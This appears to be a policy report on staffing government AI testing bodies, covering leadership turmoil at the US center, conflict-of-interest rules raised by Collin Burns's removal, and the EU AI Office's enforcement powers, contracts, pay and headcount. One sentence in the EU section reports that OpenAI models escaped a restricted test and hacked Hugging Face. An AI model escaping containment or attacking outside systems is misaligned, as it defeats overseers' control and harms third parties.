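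Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the center. Commerce said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported that Raman was still acting head. It also reported that people had left the center, but not how many or where they had gone.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, about a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official said the move was due to coordination problems with Commerce.

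Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials from the center now report informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority. But one of its other three leaders is Kupor, whose personnel agency can grant exceptions to the limit on total federal pay for critical posts. He is therefore unusually well placed to address the center's salaries if he thinks they are a problem.

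The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST still features the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt can't have come much before the summer. The halt could hurt recruitment, because researchers build a reputation outside their own organisation through published work, and those on temporary contracts will soon need it to find another job.

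### Whether money or instability is the bigger problem

Many people outside the White House agree with Kratsios that the center needs more money. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, says the center has the right focus but too little capacity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says policymakers seldom receive briefings on frontier AI because the government lacks experts to give them. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also called for more funding.

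The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) blames the federal government for its loss of expertise and calls on it to start rebuilding now. According to the commentary, skilled people leave or stay away because they can't tell who will be in charge next year or whether anyone will use their work.

Low funding is a good explanation for the center's size but not for what happened in 2026, when the budget was the same as in the two years before. The leadership, the chain of command and the freedom to publish did change that year. If The Information's report is right, Kratsios had been invited to help run the center since April, which gave him a reason to talk about money rather than management.

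Low pay doesn't seem to have kept all the best people away. Transformer wrote in July that the center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. AISI has also built a strong team with a similar top salary. AISI can hire foreigners and offers its staff more computing power, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a body with a top salary of around $197,000 can recruit good researchers if the rest of the offer is attractive.

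Apart from pay, working at the center has become less attractive. Transformer described a dispute over a frontier model that ended up offline. The center seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its findings apparently had little influence on a decision shaped by presidential advisers and business leaders. Researchers who take a large pay cut to influence policy may not stay long if this happens often.

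As of September 30, the last day of the federal fiscal year, NIST's careers page for the center listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The center may have spent its money, or it may have been waiting for a director and a decision about its future. If it isn't advertising posts, low salaries can't be the immediate reason they are empty. The pause is especially damaging because the center relies on people who stay only briefly, so it has to keep hiring replacements.

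H.R. 9363 would partly address both problems. Doubling the budget would pay for more staff, and establishing the center in law would make it harder for a future administration to abolish or rename it. But the law couldn't guarantee a competent director or stop the White House from ignoring the center's results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests another way around the federal rules. Commerce would sponsor a new research center, run by an outside organization with public money. Its staff wouldn't be civil servants, so the center could pay them more than the federal ceiling and would probably lose fewer of them with each change of director. It would still take its assignments from Commerce, and government officials would still have to decide what to do with the results.

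## Collin Burns's four days as director: judging a former employer

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run its AI testing center, then still called CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he had the experience governments find hardest to hire. The White House forced him out within days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, whose Mythos model the center was assessing. Federal law has detailed rules for officials who have to judge a former employer, but the published accounts of his removal don't mention anyone applying them.

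### Two accounts of the removal

The Washington Post published the fullest account, which Slashdot summarizes in *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). According to that summary, Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Anonymous sources told the Post that officials were concerned that he had worked at a company fighting bitterly with the administration. One of them added that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection.

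The Commerce Department's version was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article says Burns was still being onboarded when Commerce picked Chris Fall instead. The department statement it quotes doesn't include that detail, and a note at the end says an earlier version of the article described Burns as leaving CAISI.

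Both accounts could be true, since a new federal employee may spend the first week on paperwork and briefings. The onboarding version makes his departure sound like a change of plan rather than a dismissal. Later reports mostly described Burns as a director who had lost his job. MeriTalk counted his exit as a director's resignation, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the director was "hired and then fired within days".

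It is less clear whether the White House objected to Burns himself or to being surprised by his appointment. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, mentioned a lack of internal vetting as well as his ties to Anthropic. If surprise was the main problem, a few conversations before he started might have saved the appointment, or at least kept him from resigning from his previous job for one he soon lost.

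### What happened to his Anthropic shares

Shares are the easiest part of a conflict like this to remove, but the evidence that Burns had already given his up is weak. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in a post that Burns had relocated for the job and given up valuable shares in Anthropic. Ball may well have known, but he was defending Burns at the time, and "given up" could mean that Burns had sold shares he already owned, lost unvested ones by resigning, or promised to sell later.

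The case of Jacob Coxon, another researcher, shows why the difference matters. He left Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, and told Axios that he quit two months before his equity would have vested. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any stock vests, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon therefore left with no Anthropic shares, but he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Burns had worked for the same two companies, so a full answer would have to cover his OpenAI stock too. Ball's post, as Slashdot relays it, doesn't mention OpenAI stock.

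Anthropic let some current and former employees sell shares that same April, so Burns may have had a chance to sell, but none of these accounts says he did. A financial disclosure form might have settled the question, but new senior officials generally have 30 days to file one, and Burns was director for only four days.

### What federal law requires

A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from taking part in a particular matter that could affect their own finances or the holdings of a spouse or minor child. Giving advice and carrying out an investigation both qualify as taking part, so an auditor could break the law by running a test or by drafting its summary. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation. The restriction lasts as long as the official keeps the holding, even if they left the lab ten years ago.

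The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the detailed rules, has long exempted small holdings of listed stock. Officials can work on a matter involving a particular company if they own no more than $15,000 of listed stock in all the companies the matter affects. They can also own diversified funds that include the company. The exemption for small holdings doesn't cover shares in a private company, so even $500 of stock in an unlisted lab can keep a tester from evaluating its models.

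An agency can waive section 208 for one person. The official who appointed that person must first learn the full extent of the holding and then find in writing that it is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the person's work. A waiver is reasonable for someone with a few thousand dollars of stock, but it would be hard to justify for a lab researcher whose shares are worth more than ten years of federal salary.

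An ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers a recruit's ties to a former employer even if the recruit has no shares left. For one year after leaving a company, an official should stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can still allow the work if the government's need for that person outweighs the doubt. It considers, among other things, how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the person would have, and whether someone else could do the work. Burns came to the center from Anthropic, so this rule would almost certainly have applied to him.

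Another regulation, 5 CFR 2635.503, covers special payments from a former employer. Suppose a lab learns that a researcher is leaving for government and gives her $50,000 of stock that she would otherwise have lost. Because the payment exceeds $10,000 and falls outside the lab's normal benefits, she can't work on any matter involving the lab for two years after receiving it, unless she gets a waiver. The ban doesn't apply if the lab has a written policy of doing this for everyone who leaves. A lab could easily compensate a recruit for some of her unvested equity, but doing so as a special favour would make her less useful to the government.

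An official who has to sell assets can postpone the capital gains tax until they sell the replacement investment. To do this, they need a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics and must put the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days. A hypothetical official selling $2 million of stock that cost almost nothing would normally owe about $476,000 at the top federal rate of 23.8%, but with a certificate could reinvest the whole $2 million. Temporary advisers who serve as special government employees don't qualify.

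The official must have the certificate before selling, and only people already in government can get one. A recruit from a lab can therefore postpone the tax only by waiting to sell until after starting the job, and has to stay out of the lab's affairs until the sale is complete. Selling before the first day removes the conflict but means paying the tax immediately.

### Private shares and what a listing would change

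That wait might be a few days for listed stock. Private labs usually restrict transfers of their shares, and staff may have to wait for the company to organise a sale, which may happen once a year or less. The official would then need permission to sell from a company they are supposed to be judging, and perhaps depend on it for the price. Britain dealt with the price problem for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, by using the value of his shares on the day he took office, whereas an American official normally gets whatever the buyer pays.

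Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list on the stock market by September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). A listing would give their shares a public price and ready buyers, although employees often have to wait several months before they can sell. The exemption for small holdings would also start to apply, but at the $74 a share that press accounts assumed for Anthropic, it would cover about 200 shares, too few to help most people who had worked there for long.

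A stock market listing by Anthropic would also create conflicts of interest for testers who have never worked at a lab. They could buy its shares, and they may know weeks before the market that a model has failed a security test. Trading on that knowledge would be illegal, as the STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed for federal employees. But the agency would have to check the investments of its whole staff, including the biologists and programmers hired from universities.

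### Recusal in a team of ten

A hypothetical example shows how much recusal hampers a small team. A testing center has ten evaluators, four of whom left Lab A within the past year and have sold their shares. Only one of the other six has trained a frontier model. Labs A, B and C each submit a model at a different time and give the center ten working days to test it.

| Model from | Evaluators available | Person-days of testing | Evaluators who have trained a frontier model |
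|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 6 | 60 | 1 |
| Lab B | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| Lab C | 10 | 100 | 5 |

The center loses 40 of 300 person-days over the year, or 13%, but the effect on Lab A's testing is much larger. Lab A has sent the most people into government, and its model gets the weakest examination. The center tests it 40% less than its rivals' models, and does so with one person who has trained such a system instead of five.

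The center can reduce this loss. The four can still build software that it will use on every lab's model, since that is probably not a matter involving Lab A in particular. They can also return to Lab A's models after a year. If each of them stays for two years and they arrive at different times, only about two will be in their first year at any time, leaving eight people for Lab A.

All of this depends on the four having sold their shares in Lab A. If they had kept the stock, they could not work on tests of Lab A until they sold it. They might also have to stay out of tests on Labs B and C, because a bad result that delays a rival's product could raise the value of Lab A. Section 208 can also cover general policy if it concerns a small, identifiable group of companies, as a testing standard for three labs would. In the worst case, six evaluators would have to test every model, and the center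 would be paying four others who could do very little of the work it hired them for.

The same rules are much more disruptive for a director than for a junior tester. When a tester steps aside, a colleague can run the same software on the same model. A director decides which models to test first, how many people to assign, what to tell the White House and how alarming to make it sound. A director recused from Lab A would have to leave those decisions to a deputy, who knows the director's views and depends on the director for promotion. Decisions about Lab A also affect the other labs, because assigning more staff to its model leaves fewer for theirs.

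Recusal would have been especially awkward for Burns because Mythos was the center's most pressing case in April 2026. He would have had to stay out of it or get special permission to take part. Under the tests for that permission, the difficulty of reassigning a director's work counts in favor, but its sensitivity and the wide discretion it involves count against. If he also had OpenAI shares, he would have started the job barred from matters involving two of the largest labs.

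### Whether selling the shares is enough

Supporters of hiring from labs can argue that these rules already deal with the serious conflicts of interest. Disclosure reveals financial interests, divestiture removes them, and a year's recusal gives loyalties some time to fade. Excluding everyone with a lab background would rule out the people a testing body is short of. The benefits of removing Burns are hard to see. His replacement, Fall, left after three months, and the center has had no permanent director since.

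Removing someone in this way also makes the next recruit harder to find. To take the job, a lab researcher must resign and may have to sell or forfeit shares and move house. Burns's case suggests that a recruit could do all this and still lose the job in the first week if a more senior official objects. Ball called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal".

There is a good reason to make government auditors sell their shares. In the comments on *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, an essay by someone about to join Anthropic to work on its model's character, a reader argued that people in such a role shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they conclude that a model is unsafe. The writer had already acknowledged some risk that his incentives would be distorted, and he planned to keep his finances comfortable even if the shares fell. Outsiders can't check that personal promise,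 and an auditor who has sold all their shares doesn't need to make one.

But selling shares doesn't end friendships or rivalries, or change what someone learned to regard as an acceptable risk. The law also restricts work on rivals much less than work on former employers. Once former Anthropic staff have sold their shares, the one-year rule doesn't stop them from testing OpenAI's models on their first day. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the two companies now compete for customers, staff and investors. Coxon, who had worked at both, complained of "excessive paranoia" in the industry about OpenAI and China, according to the Free Press Journal. A tester who had picked up that attitude might examine OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic without noticing.

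The center could extend recusal to a former employer's competitors, but in the example above this would leave six people for every model, and the other four could not work on any. A better safeguard for testers is to have someone without lab ties rerun a sample of their work. Tests produce logs and scores, so a colleague can often catch a tester who gave up too early on one company's model.

That safeguard works poorly for a director. Nobody can rerun a decision to brief the president on Tuesday instead of Friday, or to describe a finding as "moderate". Publishing the results would let outsiders judge some of these choices, but the center stopped publishing them in 2026. The risk of lasting loyalty is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep lab researchers out of testing jobs, but a much stronger reason to want a director who left the industry some years ago. If the government appoints someone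 straight from a lab, it could give decisions about that lab to an official outside the director's control.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The center had already faced a fight over an appointment, mainly about the appointee's beliefs. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to what was then the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Commerce appointed Christiano head of AI safety the next month.

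Christiano had professional ties to the labs as well. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded a nonprofit that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. He also served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, and left it to join the government. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members have no financial stake in the company.

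Under US ethics rules, the one-year rule did not apply to Christiano's job at OpenAI because it had ended too long before. His place on the trust was recent. It is debatable whether serving the trust counts as serving Anthropic, but the regulation lets officials seek advice about any relationship that might make people doubt their impartiality. Section 208 would apply only if he had a financial interest.

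No rule treats a belief about the dangers of AI as a conflict of interest, and it is hard to see how one could. Many researchers went into AI safety because they hold such beliefs, and a candidate who thinks the dangers are exaggerated also has a belief about them. The NIST employees' concern was more reasonable if they thought the institute would hire mainly people who agreed with Christiano. The solution to that is to recruit staff with a range of views, and recusing Christiano from any decision would not have helped.

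Burns lost his job over his connection to Anthropic, but Christiano, who also had one, was still at the center in July 2026, according to Transformer. Christiano held a less prominent post, had never been an Anthropic employee, and had been in government for two years by the time Burns arrived. It is impossible to say which of these differences protected him.

### Objections to Anthropic itself

The timing of Burns's removal suggests that politics mattered more than ethics law. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Some of the hostility was partisan. The Information reported that Anthropic had annoyed Trump's AI officials by hiring several former members of the Biden administration.

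Six days before Burns lost the job, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) accused a senior Biden adviser of bringing in staff who then pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, which some people called a conflict of interest. A conflict under section 208 would depend on whether the staff, or an organisation that still employed them, stood to gain or lose money from the decisions they worked on. A shared funder doesn't establish that, though it may be a fair reason to ask.

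Relations with Anthropic were improving when the White House removed Burns. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #165*, describes a "productive" meeting between the company's chief executive and the White House chief of staff, followed by a move to give federal agencies access to Mythos. Trump said that Anthropic's people tended to be on the "radical left" but that "we get along with them". Some officials apparently still didn't want someone from Anthropic running the government's tests.

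The administration has been more relaxed about other ties to the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, and in 2025 the White House gave him written waivers that let him keep some of his investments. When his 130 days in that role ran out in March 2026, he became co-chair of the president's science council, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, develops AI models. Members of advisory councils can get a waiver on easier terms, if the need for their services outweighs the conflict, and giving advice is different from running tests. Even so, if the administration had been worried mainly about financial conflicts, it would hardly have objected more to Burns than to Sacks.

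A president is entitled to want senior officials he trusts, and distrust of a company's former staff may be a lawful reason to choose someone else. But a candidate can't remove that objection. Even if Burns had sold all his shares and stayed out of every decision about Anthropic, he would still have been a former Anthropic researcher. A government with this objection should therefore raise it before the candidate resigns from the lab.

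Choosing a director with no ties to Anthropic didn't make the center neutral towards the company either. In June the Commerce Department, the center's parent, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, citing national security. A director who had seen his predecessor lose the job over Anthropic would have had reason to avoid seeming friendly to the company, and the conflict-of-interest rules don't cover that pressure.

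## The EU AI Office: enforcement powers and European staff contracts

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and impose fines, whereas AISI and CAISI rely on the labs' cooperation. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, whose safety unit has about 40 people. The Commission pays them on ordinary EU scales, with no equivalent of AISI's allowance, and starts many of them on one-year contracts.

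### The staff that enforcement requires

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with €40 billion in turnover, that is €1.2 billion. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the law, or if the Commission suspects a risk of large-scale harm. It can request access to the model and its source code. The testers need much the same skills as AISI's, but their results may also be used as evidence. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, so the AI Office has to document its tests well enough to defend them against objections from the people who built the model.

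The office therefore needs lawyers and case managers as well as testers. The European Commission's July recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), advertises for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to work together on cases. It divides the technology specialists into ten groups, with skills ranging from training large models to protecting them from theft. Legal officers can qualify with experience representing regulated companies, so moves between industry and the office matter for lawyers too.

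Recruits from labs could be especially useful for judging a company's own safety claims. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. Until something like it exists, someone who has sat in the meetings where labs make these choices will have a better idea of what to ask.

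The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests, on safety, security and independent testing, went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Sending these requests takes few people, but checking the answers takes many more, and an Article 92 evaluation would take more still.

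The law also leaves gaps that extra staff couldn't fill. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. This would let the office see the labs' work more closely before release, but placing three people at each of five labs would take 15 staff, more than a third of the safety unit. Those staff would also work every day alongside the people they were supposed to judge.

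### Contracts and nationality

The AI Office can fill a post in four ways:

| Type of staff | Usual source | Length of service |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | People who pass an EU competition | Indefinite |
| Temporary agent | Outside specialists, if no official or successful competition candidate fits | 1–3 years, plus one extension of up to 2 years |
| Contract agent | Outside applicants registered in an EU database | 1 year, extendable to 6 in total |
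| Seconded national expert | Mostly national governments | Normally up to 4 years |

Permanent posts offer more job security than a lab can, but the competitions for them are slow and test general aptitude as well as specialist knowledge. Seconded national experts are still paid by their home employers, and the Commission adds a daily allowance. The European Commission (2024) sought a digital policy specialist for the AI Office through secondment. Secondment can bring in someone from a national regulator, but few national governments have people who have trained frontier models.

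That leaves temporary and contract agent posts as the main routes for lab researchers. All applicants must know two official EU languages and be citizens of an EU country. The American center also has a citizenship rule.

The citizenship rule leaves a small pool of candidates. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay, or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. The Commission also faces pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member countries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was more likely an unspoken political wish than a formal requirement.

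Transformer reports that hiring takes several months and that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. The delay comes from the process described in the 2026 notice, which required applicants to register in the EU database and submit a separate form by September 8 for jobs that will open during 2027. When a post opens, the office picks the best matches from its list and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, though passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer.

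The first contract then lasts only a year, so a recruit from a lab would take much the same risk as one joining the American center. In tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain said the Commission must offer secure contracts and competitive pay, among other things.

### Pay after tax

The EU pays its administrators by grade, and specialists hired from outside start near the bottom. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) sought a team leader for the AI Office with at least five years' legal experience, including four in leadership. An outsider hired as a temporary agent would normally start at AD5, the lowest administrator grade, unless a recent or planned competition in the field set a higher grade. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7, partly in response to the labour market, but AD8 only "under very exceptional circumstances".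 The post was open to grades up to AD12, so an existing official could do the same job on much higher pay.

Technology specialists hired as contract agents belong to Function Group IV, the highest contract group. *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) put pay for other jobs in that group at about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, or €49,200 to €103,200 a year. Transformer found a similar range, $55,000 to $120,000, in job postings the following year. The EU adjusts its pay scales every year, so the 2026 figures are probably a little higher.

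The tax rules make these salaries worth more than they look. EU staff pay tax to the EU and are exempt from national income tax on their salary, according to a European Commission recruitment notice. Staff who move to Belgium for the job may also receive an expatriation allowance, normally 16% of the total of basic pay and family allowances.

AISI's top package of £145,000 is worth about €165,000, 60% more than the €103,200 at the top of the EU contract range. But British income tax and national insurance would reduce it to roughly £89,000. The top EU salary is worth about £90,000 before EU tax and social contributions reduce it and the expatriation allowance adds to it, so take-home pay at the top might be fairly similar. The EU compares less well at the bottom, where its range starts at about £43,000 and AISI's lowest technical package is £65,000.

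The AI Office's pay therefore puts it at a bigger disadvantage against the labs than against AISI. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Even so, at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, perhaps as much for its computing power and larger technical team as for money.

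### Planned and actual headcount

The EU AI Office has roughly reached the staffing level the Commission promised for its opening, about two years late. In February 2024 the Commission expected to need some 100 people, 80 of them from outside, according to Euronews (2024). By May it was promising more than 140 when the office opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and hoped to add 35 by the end of the year. In August 2026 a Commission official gave the total as about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

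Most of these people don't supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and innovation. The two units that enforce the law, one for regulation and compliance and one for safety, had a total of 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The safety unit had 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 according to tportal, which was relaying a Politico report.

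Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, gave a slightly higher figure earlier in 2026, telling a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit therefore has between 20 and 40 technical people, compared with more than 100 at AISI. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, but no other count shows such a jump, and the number may refer to the existing unit.

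The Commission expects to add about 40 contract agents to the two units in 2027, if the EU budget allows. That would bring them to about 111, including the paralegals and operations staff, if nobody leaves. Outside estimates of what is needed are much higher:

- Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units.
- Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.
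- Dagens PS gave an estimate of more than 150 for the most powerful models.

These judgements come from people who want strong enforcement. A small team could still do useful work by concentrating on a few developers, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, recommended in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). She thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. By early autumn, Voss was complaining that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

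### Senior posts and recruits from the labs

The safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, filled in until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms and technology policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. His appointment avoided the conflict of interest that a director from a lab would bring, but made the unit more dependent on its specialists for technical judgement.

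The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until summer 2026, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office therefore prepared for enforcement without a lead scientific adviser, whose duties include model testing and evaluation.

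The office attracted some strong researchers despite these delays. Its early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025 but has since left. The office can therefore attract people with industry experience on EU pay, but four examples are too few to judge how often it succeeds or how long recruits stay.

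EU law deals with a recruit's conflicts of interest earlier than American law does. The Staff Regulations, which govern EU civil servants and largely apply to temporary and contract agents too, require candidates to declare any conflict before the Commission hires them. Staff can't keep a financial interest in a company under the Commission's authority if it might impair their independence. American law exempts holdings of up to $15,000 in listed stock, but the EU rules set no threshold, so the Commission has to judge each case.

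As at AISI, the public can't check how the rules work for individual testers, because the Commission normally doesn't name junior officials.

### Borrowing expertise from outside

Article 68 of the AI Act gives the office a second source of experts, a scientific panel that now has 60 members and first met in summer 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel advises on testing methods and can warn the office about a dangerous model, and a warning may lead to an Article 92 evaluation.

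Panel members must have relevant expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The office discloses less about its own testers. But Article 68 doesn't specify how long ago a member must have left a lab, or whether a research grant from one counts as dependence. These questions matter because universities in this field often rely on companies for money and computing power.

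Under Article 69, national governments may have to pay fees for the panel's help, with the amounts left to separate implementing rules. The AI Act itself sets no fee for panel members' work for the AI Office. If payment is low, the panel will mostly suit academics whose universities already pay them, and they may have little time for a long evaluation.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out Article 92 evaluations on its behalf. They may come from the panel or elsewhere, but all must meet the same independence criteria. The AI Act doesn't expressly apply those criteria to firms that only build tests for the office, although such a firm could also bias the results by making a test too easy. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

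In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the Commission for hiring consultants with commercial interests in AI to help organise the drafting of its code of practice for developers. The consultants weren't testing models, so their conflict of interest was less direct than it would be for an evaluation firm that also wanted the labs as customers. Requiring contractors to publish the same declarations as panel members would be a simple improvement.

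### Taking a job after leaving

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires former staff to tell the Commission about any job they want to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it is related to work they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, they may take the job. Former staff must also protect confidential information indefinitely.

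The Commission can stop a tester from joining a lab at all, which is a broader power than the American one-year restriction on lobbying by senior officials. EU rules also, in principle, ban senior officials from lobbying former colleagues for 12 months about matters the officials handled.

The Commission has rarely used its power to forbid staff from taking a job elsewhere. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined 100 files on staff moves in an inquiry that ended in 2022. She found that the Commission was reluctant to refuse moves and usually allowed them with conditions, such as avoiding certain topics or contacts. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, urged the Commission to forbid jobs temporarily when such conditions couldn't remove the risk or nobody could monitor them. She also suggested approving some moves only if the new employer published the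 conditions on its website.

The Commission would find it particularly hard to monitor what a former AI tester told new colleagues at a lab.

O'Reilly had taken a firmer line in a 2020 case, finding that the European Banking Authority should not have let its executive director leave to run a financial lobby group. The authority accepted her recommendations, but the director had already started his new job. Her findings aren't binding, and an inquiry that begins after someone has moved can do little about what they already know.

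A strict approach would also be hard on contract agents. By law they can stay for six years at most, and the office might not renew their contracts after the first year. If most of their work has involved frontier models, nearly every lab job will be related to it. A two-year ban on such jobs could leave specialists without work in their own field because their contracts had run out, and people considering a move to Brussels would consider that risk. The Commission could make a ban fairer by offering longer contracts or paying people while they wait.

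The Commission must publish a yearly list of the moves by senior officials that it has assessed for lobbying risks. This requirement does not cover ordinary testers, so the public may never learn how many of them leave for labs or on what conditions.

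## Secondments, fellowships and the US Tech Force

A government that can't match a lab's pay can borrow a specialist for a year or two, and the specialist's usual employer may cover part of the cost. American law has long made it easier to borrow staff from universities and nonprofits than from companies. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, takes company staff, including OpenAI's, and lets them keep stock they have yet to receive. But its advertised jobs involve building and protecting the government's own systems, not testing frontier models.

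### Who pays and who is in charge

The government body normally directs the daily work of the people it borrows, whoever pays their salaries. Most of the American terms in the table come from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

| Arrangement | Who pays | Usual length | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | Agency, home institution or both | 2 years, plus up to 2 more | Generally as for federal employees |
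| Privately funded fellowship using the IPA | A foundation, through the home institution | As above | As above |
| Outside expert or consultant | Agency, or home employer if the expert waives federal pay | Renewable if the work is occasional | As for federal employees, but lighter for special government employees |
| NIST guest researcher | Usually the home institution | By agreement | Largely by agreement |
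| UK secondee | Home employer, often with a refund from the department | Up to 2 years | The department manages any conflict |

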